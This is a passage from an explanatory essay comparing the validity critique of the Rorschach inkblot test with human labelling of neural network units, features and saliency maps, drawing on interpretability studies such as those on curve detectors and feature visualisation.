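# Does the validity critique of the Rorschach test apply to human readings of neural network features?

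## The inkblot test and the naming of parts of a neural network

In the Rorschach test, a person looks at ten inkblots and says what each might be, and a psychologist draws conclusions about the person from the answers. It is the best known of the projective tests, which show people ambiguous material on the assumption that their answers reveal something about their personality. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s. Critics say that scorers disagree too often, that interpreters tend to find what they expect, and that most of the scores predict little about the people who take the test.

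People who study neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence, have a practice that looks similar to inkblot reading on the surface. A network consists of many small numerical parts whose functions nobody assigned. To find out what a part does, researchers gather pictures, passages of text or heat maps connected with it, examine them, and write down what the part seems to represent, such as curves or dog fur. Whether the old objections to the inkblot test apply to these readings depends a good deal on the details of both practices.

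### A session with the inkblots

Hermann Rorschach, a Swiss psychiatrist, published the test in 1921 after trying out and refining several versions of the blots. The test's ten blots are all symmetrical, and five are black and white while five contain colour. Psychologists still use his pictures, though they have changed nearly everything else about the test.

The examiner hands over the cards one at a time, asks "What might this be?", and writes down the answers word for word. Usually the examiner then goes through the cards again, asking where on the blot the person saw each thing and what made it look like that. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, estimate that the session with the client takes about 45 minutes, and that scoring and interpretation take another hour and a half to two hours.

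A scorer turns the answers into codes. The scorer can look for more than a hundred characteristics, most of which fall under three headings. Content is what the person saw, such as a human figure, an animal or food. Location is where they saw it, which can be the whole blot, a part that many people pick out, an odd detail or the white space. Determinants are the properties that led to the answer, such as shape, colour or shading. Movement also counts as a determinant, although the ink is still and the person has to imagine it moving.

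*Introduction to R-PAS* (Mihura and Meyer, 2018), a guide to one current scoring system, gives sample answers with their codes. "People dancing" earns a code for human movement. "An airplane with a red wing" is a colour answer in which shape comes first, "pink cotton candy; sort of curved" is one in which colour comes first, and "this blue stuff is water" has colour but no shape. The scorer also judges how well each object fits the outline of the blot. A bat on the first card counts as a "popular" answer because so many people see one there.

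The scorer then calculates summary scores. One is the percentage of answers that fit the blot badly. Another is a weighted sum for colour, in which an answer that uses colour and no shape counts 1.5, one that uses colour more than shape counts 1, and one that uses shape more than colour counts 0.5. The examiner compares each score with norms, the scores of a sample of ordinary people, to see whether it is high or low.

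Interpretation starts only at this point. In the system that Mihura and Meyer describe, answers that describe human movement reflect an ability to imagine other people's experiences, which contributes to empathy. A high percentage of answers that fit the blot badly is read as a sign of distorted perception and therefore of poor judgement in daily life. The examiner is supposed to interpret these results alongside other information about the client, such as questionnaires.

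Scoring and interpretation can fail separately, so it helps to keep them apart. Two scorers might agree on every instance of human movement even if human movement had nothing to do with empathy. Or human movement might be connected with empathy, but the connection would be useless in practice if scorers could not agree on which answers to count. Critics attacked both the scoring and the interpretation, and a good defence of one does not answer the criticism of the other.

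The usual reason for expecting inkblot responses to reveal personality is the projective hypothesis. It holds that people draw on their own needs and experiences when they interpret something ambiguous, so an interpreter can infer things about them from their answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues regard the mild form of this idea, that personality has some influence on such interpretations, as relatively uncontroversial. That is a much weaker claim than that a particular score measures a particular trait. Some of the test's proponents, including Rorschach himself, put less weight on projection and treated the blots mainly as a perceptual task.

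### The dispute in outline

The test reached the United States in the late 1920s and 1930s, and American psychologists developed five competing systems for giving and scoring it. In the 1950s and 1960s, critics often complained that there was no standard way to give the test, that its norms were inadequate, and that the evidence that scoring was consistent and scores were meaningful was weak or missing. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote in 1965 that one might measure progress in clinical psychology by "the speed and thoroughness with which it gets over the Rorschach".

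Clinical psychologists kept using the Rorschach. In 1974 the American psychologist John Exner published the Comprehensive System, which he meant to replace the five competing systems. It had detailed rules for administration and scoring and, as it grew, extensive norms for adults and children. Exner also reported strikingly good results from hundreds of studies by his own organisation, Rorschach Workshops, but most of those studies were never published. His system became the most widely used in the United States, and in 1998 a board of the American Psychological Association commended him for the test's "resurrection". A 1992 estimate put the number of Rorschachs given each year at six million.

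A second wave of criticism came in the 1990s, this time aimed at the Comprehensive System. Wood, Garb and others questioned its norms, the consistency of its scoring and the validity of its scores. They also asked to see the unpublished studies but, according to Lilienfeld and colleagues, were told that these were not available in a releasable form. Three journals ran special sections on the argument in 1999 and 2000.

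The monograph of 2000 came out of this quarrel. Its authors had taken part in it, but their verdict was more qualified than Jensen's. They thought the question of whether projective tests are valid had no sensible general answer, so they asked which scores are valid for which purposes. Only a small minority of Rorschach scores passed.

Exner died in 2006, and about two years later his heirs decided not to develop his system further. Four members of his research council and a forensic psychologist published a successor in 2011, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). It keeps the ten blots and many of the codes, but it has new international norms and reports results on a standardised scale like that of an intelligence test. The number of answers used to vary widely and affect other scores, so the examiner now asks for another answer if the person gives only one to a card, and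 takes the card back after four.

The designers of R-PAS built it around a set of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, covering 65 variables of the Comprehensive System. Mihura and colleagues published these in 2013 and found good support for some scores and little or none for others. Mihura and Meyer report that the most vocal critics then lifted their call for a moratorium on the test in clinics and courts. Both helped develop R-PAS and have a stake in its acceptance, but the critics changed their position publicly.

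### Reliability, validity and the ceiling between them

The technical terms in this dispute are easier to understand with a non-clinical example. Suppose an examiner gives every learner driver a mark out of 100.

Reliability is the consistency of a driving test's marks. Inter-rater reliability is high if two examiners in the same car give marks that rise and fall together from learner to learner. Test-retest reliability is high if learners get similar marks when they retake the test a week later. A criterion is an outside fact used to check the marks, such as the number of accidents each driver has over the next three years. Predictive validity is how well the marks predict those accidents. An insurer already knows each driver's age and address, so it wants incremental validity, which is how much the marks improve a prediction based on those facts. A test may predict accidents quite well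 and still have no incremental validity if it mostly identifies young drivers.

Reliability puts a limit on validity. The standard way to see this is to treat each observed score as a true value plus random error, and to define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Write *r*(xx) for the reliability of the score, *r*(yy) for the reliability of the criterion, and *ρ* for the correlation between the two sets of true values. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one.) If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the correlation that a researcher will observe is

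*r*(xy) = *ρ* × √( *r*(xx) × *r*(yy) ).

Since *ρ* cannot be larger than 1, the observed correlation between score and criterion cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

The Comprehensive System's Schizophrenia Index, which combines several signs of disordered thinking and perception, is an example. In one of two samples that Lilienfeld and colleagues describe, its inter-rater reliability was .45, although both scorers had advanced training in the system. With scoring this unreliable, the index's expected correlation with a perfect diagnosis (reliability 1) could be no higher than √(.45 × 1), or about .67, even if the index would track schizophrenia perfectly without scoring errors. The practical ceiling is lower because real diagnoses also contain errors and patients may answer differently on another day.

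Agreement between raters does not guarantee that their judgements are valid. Two driving examiners who both mark according to the colour of the car will agree perfectly, but their marks will not measure driving ability.

### From a unit's activations to its label

The neural network in the next example is InceptionV1, which was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort pictures into categories. It consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. The number it passes on is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies pictures well, but it does not require any unit in the middle layers to correspond to something a person could name.

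*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) closely examines one such unit, number 379 in layer 3b. The unit was active in 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Most of these activations were weak, and their frequency fell roughly exponentially as their strength increased.

Nobody could guess what the unit responds to from a list of numbers, so the next step is to run the dataset through the network and look at the unit's top-activating examples, the images it responded to most strongly. For unit 379, many of these were clocks. Each activation is a single number for a whole patch of image and does not show which part of the clock produced it, so a reader who stopped here might well have written down "clock detector" without knowing what in the clock the unit responded to.

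The researchers also had a feature visualisation, an image that a computer generates, starting from random noise, to excite the unit as strongly as possible. For unit 379, the image always showed a curve at a particular angle, even when the researchers told the program to produce varied images. This also explains the clocks, since a clock face is full of curves. The researchers settled on the label "curve detector".

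They then checked the label against ordinary images. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. The groups matched the activations well, with curves mostly at the high end and wrong-way curves at the low end. Yet the unit also responded to many images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. When the team worked out which parts of these images had activated the unit, they found faint curves that he had missed. Staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages, and he could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team concluded that in such cases the unit was better at finding curves than he was.

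That may well be right, and the team had other evidence for the label, including tests with curves they drew themselves. But the sorting exercise has an obvious weakness as a check on the label. When the reader's judgement did not match the unit's response, a second, unblinded look at ambiguous pictures resolved the mismatch in the label's favour. Also, only one person sorted the pictures, so inter-rater reliability cannot be calculated.

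A label such as "curve detector" can stand for several claims, which *Curve Detectors* separates with unusual care. It is fairly easy to show that when the unit responds strongly, the image contains a curve. It is harder to show that the curve itself causes the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Two further claims are that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no other function. A reader could accept the first claim and still doubt the other three.

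The label can also change with the material the reader sees. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit whose visualisation looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. A more varied set of visualisations included some without eyes, and one of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The label changed from "dog head" to "fur texture". *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes unit 372, which is in the same layer as the curve detector. An automatic comparison matched it most closely with cats, while to the researchers it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Both labels would fit many of the same photographs, but they describe quite different functions.

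### Features, heat maps and machine readers

No single label fits some units, which researchers call polysemantic. One in *Feature Visualization* responds to two kinds of animal face and also to the bodies of cars. The most popular explanation has been that a network needs to represent more things than it has units, so it spreads each one over many units. On this view, the natural thing to label is a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for one thing. A feature may match a single unit, but researchers more often look for a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across many units.

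A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find such directions. It learns to approximate the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. A list of activations *h* is approximated by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features and *z* gives the strength of each. In the basic version, training penalises errors in reconstructing *h* and the total size of the entries in *z*. The second penalty pushes most of those entries to zero.

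The features come out of this without names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that automated systems infer what each feature captures by pooling the inputs that activate it most. A language model usually reads a batch of this top-activating text and writes a short description, much as a person might do with a stack of clock photographs.

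A saliency map is a heat map over a single input, marking the parts that influenced the network's output. A common method calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. The reader looks at the bright areas and says what the network was relying on. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map can identify influential pixels without showing how the network uses them, and that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

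These practices are changing quickly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. This provides a kind of check on the reading, although the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The work came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

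Others think the field gave up on individual units too early. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the famous examples of polysemantic units, including his own, were misread. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each unit, counted separately) have one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the difference to newer models and better tools, but says the exact percentage also depends on what one counts as a single thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two.

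## Two ways to compare reading a network with the inkblot test

A critic who sees a researcher label a unit "curve detector" might say that this is like a Rorschach test. The critic could mean two different things, depending on whether the researcher or the network is being compared to the patient.

If the researcher is the patient, the picture for the unit is the inkblot, and the label is the researcher's answer to "What might this be?" We would then learn something about the researcher from the label, perhaps that they hoped to find curves. If the model is the patient, the photographs fed to the network are the inkblots, the unit's activations are the answers, and the researcher is the clinician who scores and interprets them.

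| Inkblot test | Researcher as patient | Model as patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inkblot | Visualisation, heat map or top-activating examples | Input to the network |
| Patient | Researcher | Network |
| Answer | Label | Activation |
| Clinician | Anyone who draws conclusions about the researcher | Researcher |
| Conclusion | What the researcher knows, expects or wants | What the unit does |

Both comparisons can fit the same piece of work. A clinician reading a patient's answers is also looking at ambiguous material, as is a researcher with a stack of clock photographs, and either may see what they expected to see. But we ask where the label came from when we treat the researcher as the patient, and whether the label is correct when we treat the model as the patient.

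### Who has made the comparison

Charles (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Learning*, compared researchers to patients taking the inkblot test. He discussed theories of how whole networks work, not labels for units. He set a diagram of a network beside an inkblot and asked readers what they saw. He also listed more than twenty ways of analysing networks and noticed that they tended to match their authors' backgrounds. For example, physicists offered interpretations from physics, and people known for their work on wavelets found connections to wavelets.

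One of his examples shows how easily this can happen. Suppose we want to describe a signal *y* as a combination of a few patterns, which are the columns of a matrix *A*. A standard method starts with a guess *β* at the strength of each pattern and improves it step by step:

*β*(*t*+1) = *P*( *β*(*t*) + *A*ᵀ(*y* − *Aβ*(*t*)) ).

Here *P* is a simple function that moves each number towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The expression inside the outer brackets equals (*I* − *A*ᵀ*A*)*β*(*t*) + *A*ᵀ*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. So each step multiplies the previous numbers by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a simple function to each result, as a layer of a neural network does. Someone who has worked on this method for years might well see it in a network. The resemblance is real, but it does not show that training has produced weights of this form.

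Charles did not think having many interpretations was a problem in itself. Engineers can derive the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking something that changes over time, in at least three ways, and it is simple enough for them to check every derivation. For deep networks, he thought validation would require the literature to converge, with researchers working out which results hold from any perspective and which depend on a particular configuration.

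Several theories of a network could be true together, like the derivations of the Kalman filter, but labels for units face a harder test. "Clock detector" and "curve detector" cannot both be full accounts of unit 379, because they imply different responses to a bare curve.

Chris Olah, who then ran a team at OpenAI that worked on interpreting AI, voiced a related concern in a March 2019 WIRED article, *Shark or Baseball*. "With interpretability work, there's often this worry that maybe you're fooling yourself," he said. The article, which does not mention inkblots, describes the risk as imposing familiar visual concepts or looking for easy explanations.

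Few if any publications seem to compare unit labels or saliency maps with the Rorschach, but the underlying worry is common. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* opens with Karl Popper's warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists, as a key challenge, distinguishing accurate explanations from the products of "human-imposed narratives".

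The closest comparison is probably the one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict social emotions. This comparison is about faults in the method of analysis, and it would apply even if the person reading the results had no expectations.

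A different line of work gives projective tests to the models themselves. In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey showed the ten Rorschach cards to three chatbots, and *GenPT* (2026) generated new projective tests for language models. This work concerns how models respond to pictures, not how people read the models' internal parts.

### Projection and the pull of the blot

The word "projection" comes from Freud, who used it for a defence in which people unconsciously attribute their own unwelcome traits and impulses to others. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that laboratory studies gave little support to the idea that projection reduces anxiety or keeps people from noticing the traits in themselves. Projective tests don't depend on Freud's version, because the projective hypothesis, which W. W. Norton's *Personality Assessment* traces to a 1939 work by Frank, assumes only that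 personality influences interpretation. The examiner then supposedly infers personality from the answers.

Working backward from the answer to the person is difficult because the blot also influences the answer. The psychologist Irving Weiner calls this influence "card pull". An interpreter who ignores it will attribute to the person something that came from the card. Meyer and Viglione, in *An Introduction to Rorschach Assessment*, give the example of two cards that tend to make people see human-like figures, such as monsters or wizards, instead of ordinary human beings. These answers are so common that the Comprehensive System classes them as popular, yet one scale, based on a theory of how people picture others, gives them a less healthy score.

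A similar problem arises with networks. The WIRED article describes how Olah's co-author Shan Carter took a set of computer-generated pictures to his daughter's second-grade class, where the children quickly decided that one blob was a dog ear. They may have said so because children know about dogs, or because the blob did look like a dog ear. The network's training data included more than 100 breeds of dog, so it could easily have developed something that responds to dog ears. We can't tell from the children's answer alone how much of it came from the picture and how much from the children.

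When we treat the model as the patient, the pull toward certain responses comes from the dataset. A researcher who labelled unit 379 a "clock detector" would be attributing to the unit something that is partly due to which photographs the dataset contains.

Exner shared Rorschach's emphasis on perception over projection, and so gave more weight to where people saw things and which properties of the blot they used. Rorschach originally called his cards "the form interpretation test", according to *Stimulus Features of the Object Relations Technique Affecting the Linguistic Qualities* (Negri and Ongis, 2021). Meyer and Viglione describe the task as a perceptual problem. The person scans the blot, chooses a part of it, compares it with remembered objects, discards the poorer matches and explains the rest to the examiner. They also point out that Rorschach deliberately added details, contours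 and colours so that each blot would contain many features resembling familiar objects.

On this view, the answers are a sample of the person's behaviour. Someone who reasons illogically about inkblots may well do so elsewhere, which is a short inference. Other scores need a longer one. For example, seeing lifeless objects in motion, such as something exploding or falling, is supposed to indicate stress. Clinicians proposed that link from experience, without an obvious reason for it, although Meyer and Viglione say later studies supported it.

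The perceptual view fits the model-as-patient comparison better than projection does, because activations are a sample of what a unit does, and we don't have to suppose that the unit is expressing something hidden. If a unit responded to curves in a thousand photographs, expecting it to do the same in the next thousand is a fairly small inference. Concluding from a few dozen passages of text that a feature represents deception would be a much larger one.

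### Why the critics aimed at the interpreter

The validity critique of the Rorschach concerned the inferences psychologists drew from what people saw in the inkblots, and the scoring and norms that supported those inferences. For example, a psychologist may be wrong to treat a reported reflection as a sign of narcissism, even though the person who saw the reflection made no mistake.

Lilienfeld and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, view construct validity as how well a person's test scores support useful inferences about what they do outside the test. The same material can support one inference but not another. For example, they suggest that some features of people's drawings of human figures may be moderately valid as indicators of artistic ability but largely or entirely invalid as indicators of mental illness.

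*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with psychological research on language models, also adopts Messick's view that validity is a single argument for an interpretation, one that draws on several kinds of evidence. These include what the test covers, how people arrive at their answers and how the scores relate to other variables. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recall that a subcommittee of the American Psychological Association first formulated the idea of construct validity while studying how proposed test standards would apply to projective tests.

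By this standard, we can ask whether the clock photographs justify the inference that unit 379 detects curves, and for which purposes, but we cannot call the unit or the photographs themselves valid or invalid. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point by comparison with neuroscience. Researchers may recover information from a network's activity that the network never uses. They may also find that changing a part affects the output without learning what the part computes.

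So most of the critique belongs to the model-as-patient comparison. Agreement between scorers, comparison groups, prediction and added value all bear on whether a clinician's conclusions about the patient are sound. The worry about projection comes from the researcher-as-patient comparison. Projection explains how an interpreter could be wrong and feel certain, but it doesn't establish that the interpreter is wrong, because a researcher who hopes to find a curve detector may actually find one.

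### Between the questionnaire and the inkblot

In 1945 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that structured and projective personality tests differ mostly in degree. Even a structured questionnaire item like "I often have headaches" is ambiguous, because people can disagree about what counts as "often". Lilienfeld and colleagues place tests on this continuum by how ambiguous the material is and how much the permitted answers can vary. Projective tests tend to rank higher on both. Open-ended answers alone don't make a test projective, since people can answer a vocabulary question like "What does 'justice' mean?" in countless ways too.

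Readings of networks fall along the same continuum. Asking someone what a unit means from a feature visualisation is close to the inkblot end, because the picture is strange and any answer is allowed. Top-activating photographs show recognisable things, though what they have in common may be unclear. Similarly, each passage of text may be clear while the pattern across the passages is not. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which people predicted a unit's responses better from top-activating photographs than from visualisations.

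A saliency map is laid over a clear photograph, but the meaning of its bright areas is open to interpretation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that people tend to infer that the AI is correct when the map highlights informative areas, but the map can highlight those areas even when the AI is wrong.

Researchers can also restrict the answers participants can give. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two further images would also activate it strongly, which makes the task much closer to a multiple-choice exam than to an inkblot test.

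A restricted format does not guarantee a valid test, however. The Szondi test showed people photographs of psychiatric patients and asked which they liked best, on the theory that they would identify with the disorder they were most prone to. Its answers were easy to record, but psychologists discredited it long ago. The multiple-choice task for networks is better in one respect, because the experimenter knows which image really activates the unit. But someone who mistakenly thinks that unit 379 detects clocks would choose a clock over a lawn and be marked correct. To expose the mistake, the experimenter would have to offer a curve that is not part of a clock.

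### The critique in six premises

The main charges against the Rorschach can be restated as claims about labels for units and features, and about readings of saliency maps:

1. The material leaves its meaning open, so more than one reading fits it.
2. Agreement does not show accuracy, because readers can share a mistake.
3. Expectation fills the gap. Where the material does not settle the matter, readers choose what they already believe or find familiar.
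4. Meaningful readings also arise where there is nothing to find, for example in an untrained network.
5. Readings predict poorly what the unit or model will do in new cases.
6. Readings add little to cheaper information, such as what one can learn from the model's inputs and outputs.

If all of these hold, a reading supports few conclusions about the network that we could not have reached with less effort. Researchers should then stop relying on such readings for important decisions, as critics of the Rorschach urged when they called for a moratorium on its use in clinics and courts.

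The conclusion is weaker if the only problems are that the material is ambiguous, readers have expectations and their agreement proves nothing. These problems would explain how readers could go wrong without anyone noticing, but would not show that they usually do. A doctor who expects influenza in January, for example, is often right. The point about agreement also applies to good tests as well as bad ones. Disagreement is more informative, since unreliable readings cannot be very accurate.

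The significance of finding meaning where there is none depends on how often it happens. Let *F* mean that a unit has a definite function and *R* that a reader finds a convincing label for it. Then

odds(*F* given *R*) = odds(*F*) × P(*R* given *F*) / P(*R* given not *F*).

Suppose readers find convincing labels for 90 per cent of units with a definite function and 80 per cent of units without one. A convincing label then multiplies the odds that a unit has a definite function by only 1.125. If readers found convincing labels for only 10 per cent of units without a definite function, it would multiply those odds by 9. Even in the first case, many of the labels for units with a definite function might be correct, but readers couldn't pick out those units by whether their labels were convincing.

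Prediction is the most important test of a label. If a label reliably predicts what a unit will do, it hardly matters that the reader began with a hunch. Lilienfeld and colleagues counted a projective score as supported only if several rigorous studies by independent researchers had found it consistently related to a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. It would be reasonable to hold methods for labelling features to a similar standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed as open questions how to validate explanations without relying on researchers' intuition, and whether predicting activations and unusual failures could provide better tests.

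A reading can predict well and still add little to what other methods already show. This mattered for the Rorschach partly because the test takes hours and the examiner needs extensive training. Proponents also said that inkblots reveal things people cannot or will not report about themselves, which is hard to maintain if the scores add nothing to a questionnaire. People who study the insides of networks often hope to find things that a model's behaviour does not reveal. An accurate label could still disappoint them if anyone watching the model's outputs would have reached the same conclusion.

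## How much a feature visualisation tells the person who looks at it

Of everything people read when they study a network, a feature visualisation looks most like an inkblot, so it is a good place to test the premise that more than one reading fits the material. Nobody can say what an inkblot really depicts, but a unit responds strongly to some images and weakly to others however people interpret its picture. Researchers can therefore check whether someone who has seen the picture can tell which images are which.

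### From noise to a picture

To make a visualisation, a program starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the network. It then calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The program changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the new image hundreds or thousands of times. The network's weights do not change.

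Write *x* for the image and *a*(*x*) for the unit's activation, averaged over all positions in the image. One step is then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *η* ∇[ *a*(*x*(*t*)) − *λR*(*x*(*t*)) ].

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, *η* sets the size of the step, and *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, weighted by *λ*. Without a penalty or similar restriction, the result tends to look like noise even though it excites the unit. Researchers can also shift, rotate and rescale the image at random between steps, which favours patterns that excite the unit under all of these changes. To get several pictures of one unit, they generate them together and reward differences between them, in case the unit responds to more than one thing.

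A simple case shows how the unit and the penalty combine. Suppose the unit only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, *a*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, and the penalty is *R*(*x*) = ½ *x*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*x*, where *C* is a table of how pixels vary together in ordinary photographs. At the best image the gradient is zero, so *w* − *λC*⁻¹*x* = 0, and therefore

*x** = *Cw* / *λ*.

The weights *w* come from the unit, while *C* comes from the researcher's idea of a natural image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so multiplying by *C* strengthens broad, smooth patterns and weakens fine detail. Two units that differ only in how they respond to fine detail would have nearly the same visualisation. Real units are not weighted sums, and nobody can separate the two contributions to their visualisations this neatly, but those visualisations still depend on both the unit and the researcher's idea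 of a natural image.

Researchers use a good deal of trial and error to make feature visualisations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that settings chosen for InceptionV1 did not work well for other networks. The best settings, as judged by the first authors, could differ even between two units in the same layer. To compare networks fairly, they wrote a program that looks for the strongest reward for variety at which the pictures still excite the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. *Don't trust your eyes* stopped some visualisations in one figure after 512 steps and others after 6 or 32, depending on what looked best.

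Researchers make feature visualisations because photographs contain too much, as the clocks did for unit 379. A visualisation should contain only what excites the unit, so that viewers can learn what that is. From 2020 onwards, a group of researchers, mostly in Tübingen, tested on people whether they can.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used a multiple-choice task that later studies adopted. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes InceptionV1. Participants chose between two new photographs, guided by reference images that activated the feature strongly and others that activated it least. The reference images were visualisations in some trials and photographs in others, and a third group of trials had none.

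Ten people who knew this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with visualisations and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualisations.

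If people know the answer in a fraction *k* of trials and guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right in the rest, their accuracy is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1. Applied to the figures above, this formula gives a *k* of 64 per cent with visualisations and 84 per cent with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, accuracy was 72 per cent with visualisations and 91 per cent with photographs, so *k* was 44 and 82 per cent. The gap in *k* was therefore 38 percentage points, up from 20 in the first experiment.

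Lay people did about as well as experts, with no significant difference between them. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret. This addresses the common suspicion that publications show only the few units whose pictures make sense. However, the researchers admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not tell how the participants had done it.

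One might object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. I have no objection to that reply, but in it they concede that photographs had an advantage.

 A visualisation could show exactly what excites a unit most and still be a poor guide to how the unit treats ordinary pictures.

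The researchers also made the experiment as easy as they could. They chose the two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activations because they wanted to know the most that viewers could learn.

### Covering part of the picture

If visualisations distinguish what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other, the square that left it highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated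 the unit more.

The team recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. One group saw visualisations of the unit beforehand, another saw top-activating photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

People who saw visualisations were right about 67 per cent of the time, and the other groups with reference images scored between 66 and 67 per cent. The group with no reference images scored 60 per cent. Two simple rules each gave about 63 per cent, almost as good as the score of people who saw visualisations. One was to always choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the other was to always choose the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. The two first authors, who had designed the task, beat the online participants by only 1 to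 6 percentage points.

So visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs, on the kind of question where they were supposed to be better. Mixing the two, as researchers often do, did not help either. The test was fairly crude, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what matters or cover something else as well. Accuracy varied a lot between units and tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. Even so, the test should have been good enough to reveal a large advantage.

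### Nine networks and a harder choice

By 2023 there were much larger vision networks. It was reasonable to hope that their units would be easier to read, because a network with more units might not need each one to represent several things. Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task again to test nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Their main comparison used 84 units from each network. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

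With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80 per cent on each of the nine networks, and none of the newer networks led to meaningfully better scores than InceptionV1. The team made visualisations for seven of the networks, because there was no generally accepted way to make them for vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Visualisations were less helpful than photographs on all seven. They worked better for a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but photographs were still much more helpful.

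The results were more worrying when the researchers made the choice slightly harder on two of the networks, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with visualisations. Using photographs from the 95th percentile made the task harder still.

The reference images still came from the very top of the activation range, so the question would have been meaningless for a unit that responded to one thing there and another lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations for a sample of units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which they took as a sign that the units behaved similarly throughout. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a unit could respond to cat faces at the top and car bodies a little lower without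 producing a second peak. Either way, a reader cannot tell from the visualisation what the unit does at more ordinary levels of activation.

Participants also had trouble telling when a visualisation had misled them. Their confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost all the networks when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw visualisations.

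A participant can choose correctly without forming an idea of what the unit represents. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* replaced the participants with a program that picks the photograph that looks most like one of the nine reference images. For early layers of one network, the program's choices predicted people's choices moderately well, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some participants may also have matched colours and textures without forming an idea they could have written down as a label.

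### Clicking on the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argued that the choice between two photographs had a more basic flaw, because participants could get the answer by elimination. If the images that activate a unit least are full of corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can work out that the other is the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

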